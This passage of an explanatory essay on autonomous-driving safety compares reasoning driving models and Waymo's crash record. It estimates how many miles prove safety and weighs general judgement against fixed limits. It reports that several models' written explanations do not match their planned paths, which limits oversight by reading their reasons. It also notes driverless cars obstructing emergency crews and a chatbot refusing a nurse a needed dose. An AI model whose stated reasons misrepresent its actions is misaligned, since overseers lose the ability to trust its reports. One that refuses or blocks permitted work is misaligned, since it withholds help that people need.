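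A later version, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 32 billion parameters, about three times as many as its predecessors. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* recommends using it as an offline teacher. Developers train smaller models to imitate it and put those in cars, so they have to test the smaller models separately.

Waymo divides the work differently, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). A fast component combines camera, lidar and radar data to locate objects. A slower vision-language model, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets the scene, and a third component uses both to plan a path. If a vehicle ahead is on fire, the slower model can prompt the car to turn round or take another route, even if the next lane is physically clear. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous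 Miles* (2026) explains that the slower model does not drive by itself because it can't respond in real time and judges positions poorly.

### Tests on rare scenarios

NVIDIA compared Alpamayo-R1 with a version that had learned to plan paths without explanations. On difficult recorded scenes, the best of Alpamayo-R1's six predicted paths was on average 0.87 metres from the human driver's path, compared with 0.99 metres for the other version. In 75 simulated scenarios, Alpamayo-R1 left the road in 11 percent of runs, compared with 17 percent for the other version. It came too close to other road users in 3 percent of runs instead of 4, a difference of about one scenario. When NVIDIA counted only the close encounters for which the car was responsible, the average distance between incidents barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.87 kilometres. The other road users in the simulations followed recorded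 paths, so they did not react to the car.

*SteerVLA* (2026) found a similar pattern in simulation. Its model beat an earlier one by 4.8 points on a general driving test and by 8.0 points on rare scenarios, with especially large gains in construction zones, at accidents and at blocked intersections.

Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, using about 1,000 recorded scenarios with road closures, accidents, bad weather and similar conditions. They scored each planned path from 0 for a crash to 10 for a path like an expert's. A smooth, safe path that ignored the navigation instruction scored 4.

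| Model | Explains its plan in words | Average score | Scenarios where it did everything it stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epona | No | 2.7 | – |
| UniAD | No | 3.3 | – |
| DMAD | No | 3.5 | – |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 3.1 | 29% |
| OneVL | Yes | 3.9 | 39% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Yes | 4.7 | 16% |
| Alpamayo 2 | Yes | 5.1 | 14% |

Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models cope better with rare scenes. This is true of three of the four reasoning models, but the fourth, AutoVLA, scored below two models that do not reason in words. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show that reasoning caused the difference in scores.

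A further experiment makes that explanation less likely. When the researchers hid the written reasoning from the part of Alpamayo 2 that plans the path, its score did not fall (5.10 without the reasoning, 5.06 with it). The benefit may come mostly from training. In *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 20,000 clips of unusual driving situations with explanations that people had checked. Training on these explanations improved a model's planning even when it wrote no explanation while driving.

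A person or monitor overseeing the model might hope to catch a bad decision by reading its reasons. In eight of the ten models that Wagner and colleagues tested, following the stated actions gave better results than following the planned path. They therefore consider the explanations more useful for auditing than people commonly assume. But for the two Alpamayo models, which planned best, the stated actions were usually worse than the planned path. With these models, someone who stopped the car whenever the stated reasons looked wrong would often prevent a good decision.

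A model can even score well while making little use of its camera. In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) damaged the images given to one driving model, for example by replacing them with random noise or shuffling their parts. Some kinds of damage changed its driving little, while others had large effects on safety. The model also received the car's speed and recent path, which are often enough to predict where the car will go next on an ordinary road.

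### Waymo's crash record

The best evidence for a general system comes from driving on public roads. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and the company publishes a comparison with human drivers in the same cities.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
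| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

This means Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020. Waymo counts its crashes regardless of fault, using the reports it must file with NHTSA. The human rates come from police reports and traffic estimates for the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary within a city.

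Police never hear about some human drivers' crashes, so Waymo assumes that 32 percent go unreported and raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74 percent lower.

The human average also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers and people in old cars. To match Waymo, careful drivers would need an injury-crash rate less than a fifth of the average. That seems unlikely, but Waymo can't calculate careful drivers' rate because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The comparison also does not adjust for time of day, although late-night driving is more dangerous. Analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). None of the cities has much snow, so the figures are weak evidence about safety in a Minnesota winter.

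The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study, supports the main result. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers judged which Waymo crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police, and found 68 percent fewer of them than for human drivers, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. Police-reportable crashes were only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than the human rate.

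IIHS criticizes the federal reporting system because companies have to report crashes but not miles. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so researchers can't calculate crash rates for its competitors. Waymo's record does not show that other companies' general systems are safe.

Crash rates also leave out harm that involves no collision. The opinion article *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (Tsipursky, 2026) lists blocked bike lanes, obstructed emergency crews and school buses passed illegally. Waymo's entries into closed freeway lanes would not have changed its injury statistics, because nobody was hurt.

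Waymo's record is strong evidence that driverless cars can be much safer than average drivers on city streets, but it does little to show that they can do without limits. Its cars achieved the 82 percent reduction while driving only in approved areas, with a separate component checking each planned path and remote staff answering requests for help.

### How many miles would be enough

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so their rate takes far longer to measure. If deaths occur independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). This falls to 5 percent when *rn* = ln 20, or about 3. A company with no deaths in *n* miles can therefore be 95 percent confident that its true rate is below 3/*n*.

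The US traffic death rate has recently been about 1.2 per 100 million miles. To show that a system is at least that safe, a company would need 3 ÷ (1.2/100 million) = 250 million miles without a death. If the human rate fell to 1.1, the company would need about 273 million. To show that its cars are five times safer than human drivers at the current rate, it would need 1.25 billion.

Waymo's 271 million miles do not establish that its cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. A single death, whoever caused it, raises the mileage needed to show this from 250 million to about 395 million, and Waymo's main comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets because it includes freeways and country roads. Waymo advises against comparing its cars with a national average.

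Waymo's cars had about three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, while the human benchmark predicts 58. Even allowing for chance, the expected number for its cars is probably below eight. Waymo's death rate could be as high as the human rate or higher only if its serious crashes were much more likely to be fatal than human drivers' serious crashes.

A safety record may not hold after a software update. If a fleet drives 5 million miles a week and receives a new version every six weeks, each version covers 30 million miles. A record without deaths over that distance shows only that the version's death rate is below 10 per 100 million miles, about eight times the human rate. Engineers can still count evidence from earlier versions if little has changed, but they have to justify that assumption. Updates can introduce faults, as when one meant to improve the predictions of Waymo's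 cars made them drive past stopped school buses.

### Failures that affect a whole fleet

The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, but cars that run the same software can fail together. Suppose a general system reduces a region's injury crashes from 1,000 a year to 180, but once every ten years a faulty update causes 500 more in one afternoon. The average is 230 a year, still a great improvement, but the region's hospitals may not be able to treat the victims of 500 crashes at once.

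The record before that afternoon would give little warning. For a fault that arrives with an update, each update counts as one trial. If a company has released 30 updates without such a fault, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of about 10 percent on the chance that any one update introduces one. Driving another hundred million miles on the same version would hardly change that figure.

A fixed limit can protect against a faulty update if engineers do not change the limit when they update the rest of the system. For example, a limit on a car's speed near pedestrians still applies if an update makes the planner choose unsafe speeds. The limit does not help if the update also stops the car from detecting pedestrians.

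### Why a bound is easier to check

Engineers can test a maximum speed by confirming that no command above it reaches the motor, but they have no comparable test for good judgement in unfamiliar scenes, because nobody can list all the scenes or always state the right response. In Huang and colleagues' project, Gemini labelled alternative manoeuvres as safe, suboptimal or unsafe, and before corrections its labels agreed with the human experts' 76 percent of the time.

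Zheng and colleagues argue that formal proof is also impractical for large general models, partly because of their size and partly because nobody has precisely specified what they should do. A good benchmark score is no substitute for a proof, since information can get lost between the model and the brakes. The researchers would concentrate proofs on the parts whose correct behaviour engineers can define.

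Supporters of general systems can fairly answer that a fixed limit is easy to check because it covers so little. For example, a car that always obeys its speed limit may still drive into a closed lane.

### General judgement inside a few hard limits

Many developers compromise by letting a general system make the decisions while a separate layer blocks the most dangerous ones. Waymo's layer checks every planned path against physical constraints and traffic laws, and the company calls it a "hard backstop". NVIDIA runs a conventional safety system beside its AI driving software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. According to TechDefused, an evaluator selects which of the two controls the car at any moment, which resembles the Simplex architecture.

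Tesla and Wayve emphasise the simplicity of a single network and appeal to the "bitter lesson", the observation that simple methods with more data and computing power tend to beat systems that contain a lot of human design. On this view, layers added to the network will eventually hold the system back. Dolgov replies that a single network is easy to start with but "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale, because of delays, inaccurate positions and the difficulty of proving it safe. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Wayve's own diagram of its system includes a "safety expert sub-system", as Understanding AI points out.

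Traffic laws are awkward to enforce as hard limits. If the backstop never lets a car pass a red light, the car will stay stopped even when a police officer waves it through. If the backstop allows exceptions, something has to judge when they apply. Waymo's layer uses AI for some of its checks, so it is not strictly a hard limit. Using AI may make the layer safer in ordinary traffic, but it also brings back some of the uncertainty that a hard limit is supposed to remove.

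Other critics think a few physical limits are not enough. Waymo described its separate check in December 2025, but its cars still entered closed freeway lanes in 2026. A car can drive between traffic cones into a closed lane while satisfying every constraint on speed and distance. Tsipursky wants regulators to test when a car may act by itself, when it must slow or stop, and who can override it. He would also define what remote staff may authorise, so that their mistakes have limits too.

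### What limits cost

Fixed limits can also cause harm, as with the blocked roads in San Francisco and the ordinary ceiling on insulin. According to Tsipursky, NHTSA warned in July 2026 of a pattern of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. A medical chatbot with a fixed ban on discussing doses will refuse even a nurse who urgently needs to know one.

These costs become more important as systems improve. Let *q* be the share of a limit's interventions in which the system was about to make a mistake. Let *H* be the average harm from such a mistake and *h* the average harm from blocking a correct action. The limit does more good than harm when

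*qH* > (1 − *q*)*h*.

If the system is wrong in half of these cases, the limit is worthwhile whenever a mistake is worse than a needless refusal. If a better system is wrong in only 5 percent of them, the limit is worthwhile only when a mistake is more than 19 times as bad as a needless refusal. So the objection to step 5 is partly right, because a limit that protected people from a crude system can do net harm when applied to a good one.

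More general systems do not necessarily make every fixed limit obsolete. Hitting a pedestrian is thousands of times worse than pausing needlessly on a quiet street, so a limit that prevents such collisions is worth keeping even if the system is nearly always right. There is less reason to keep a rule that forbids a car to cross a painted line, because crossing it on an empty road does little harm and obeying the rule may delay an ambulance.

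Developers can estimate *q* by recording each intervention and reviewing what the system would have done. They should separately count interventions during a blackout or flood, when many cars may pause at once.
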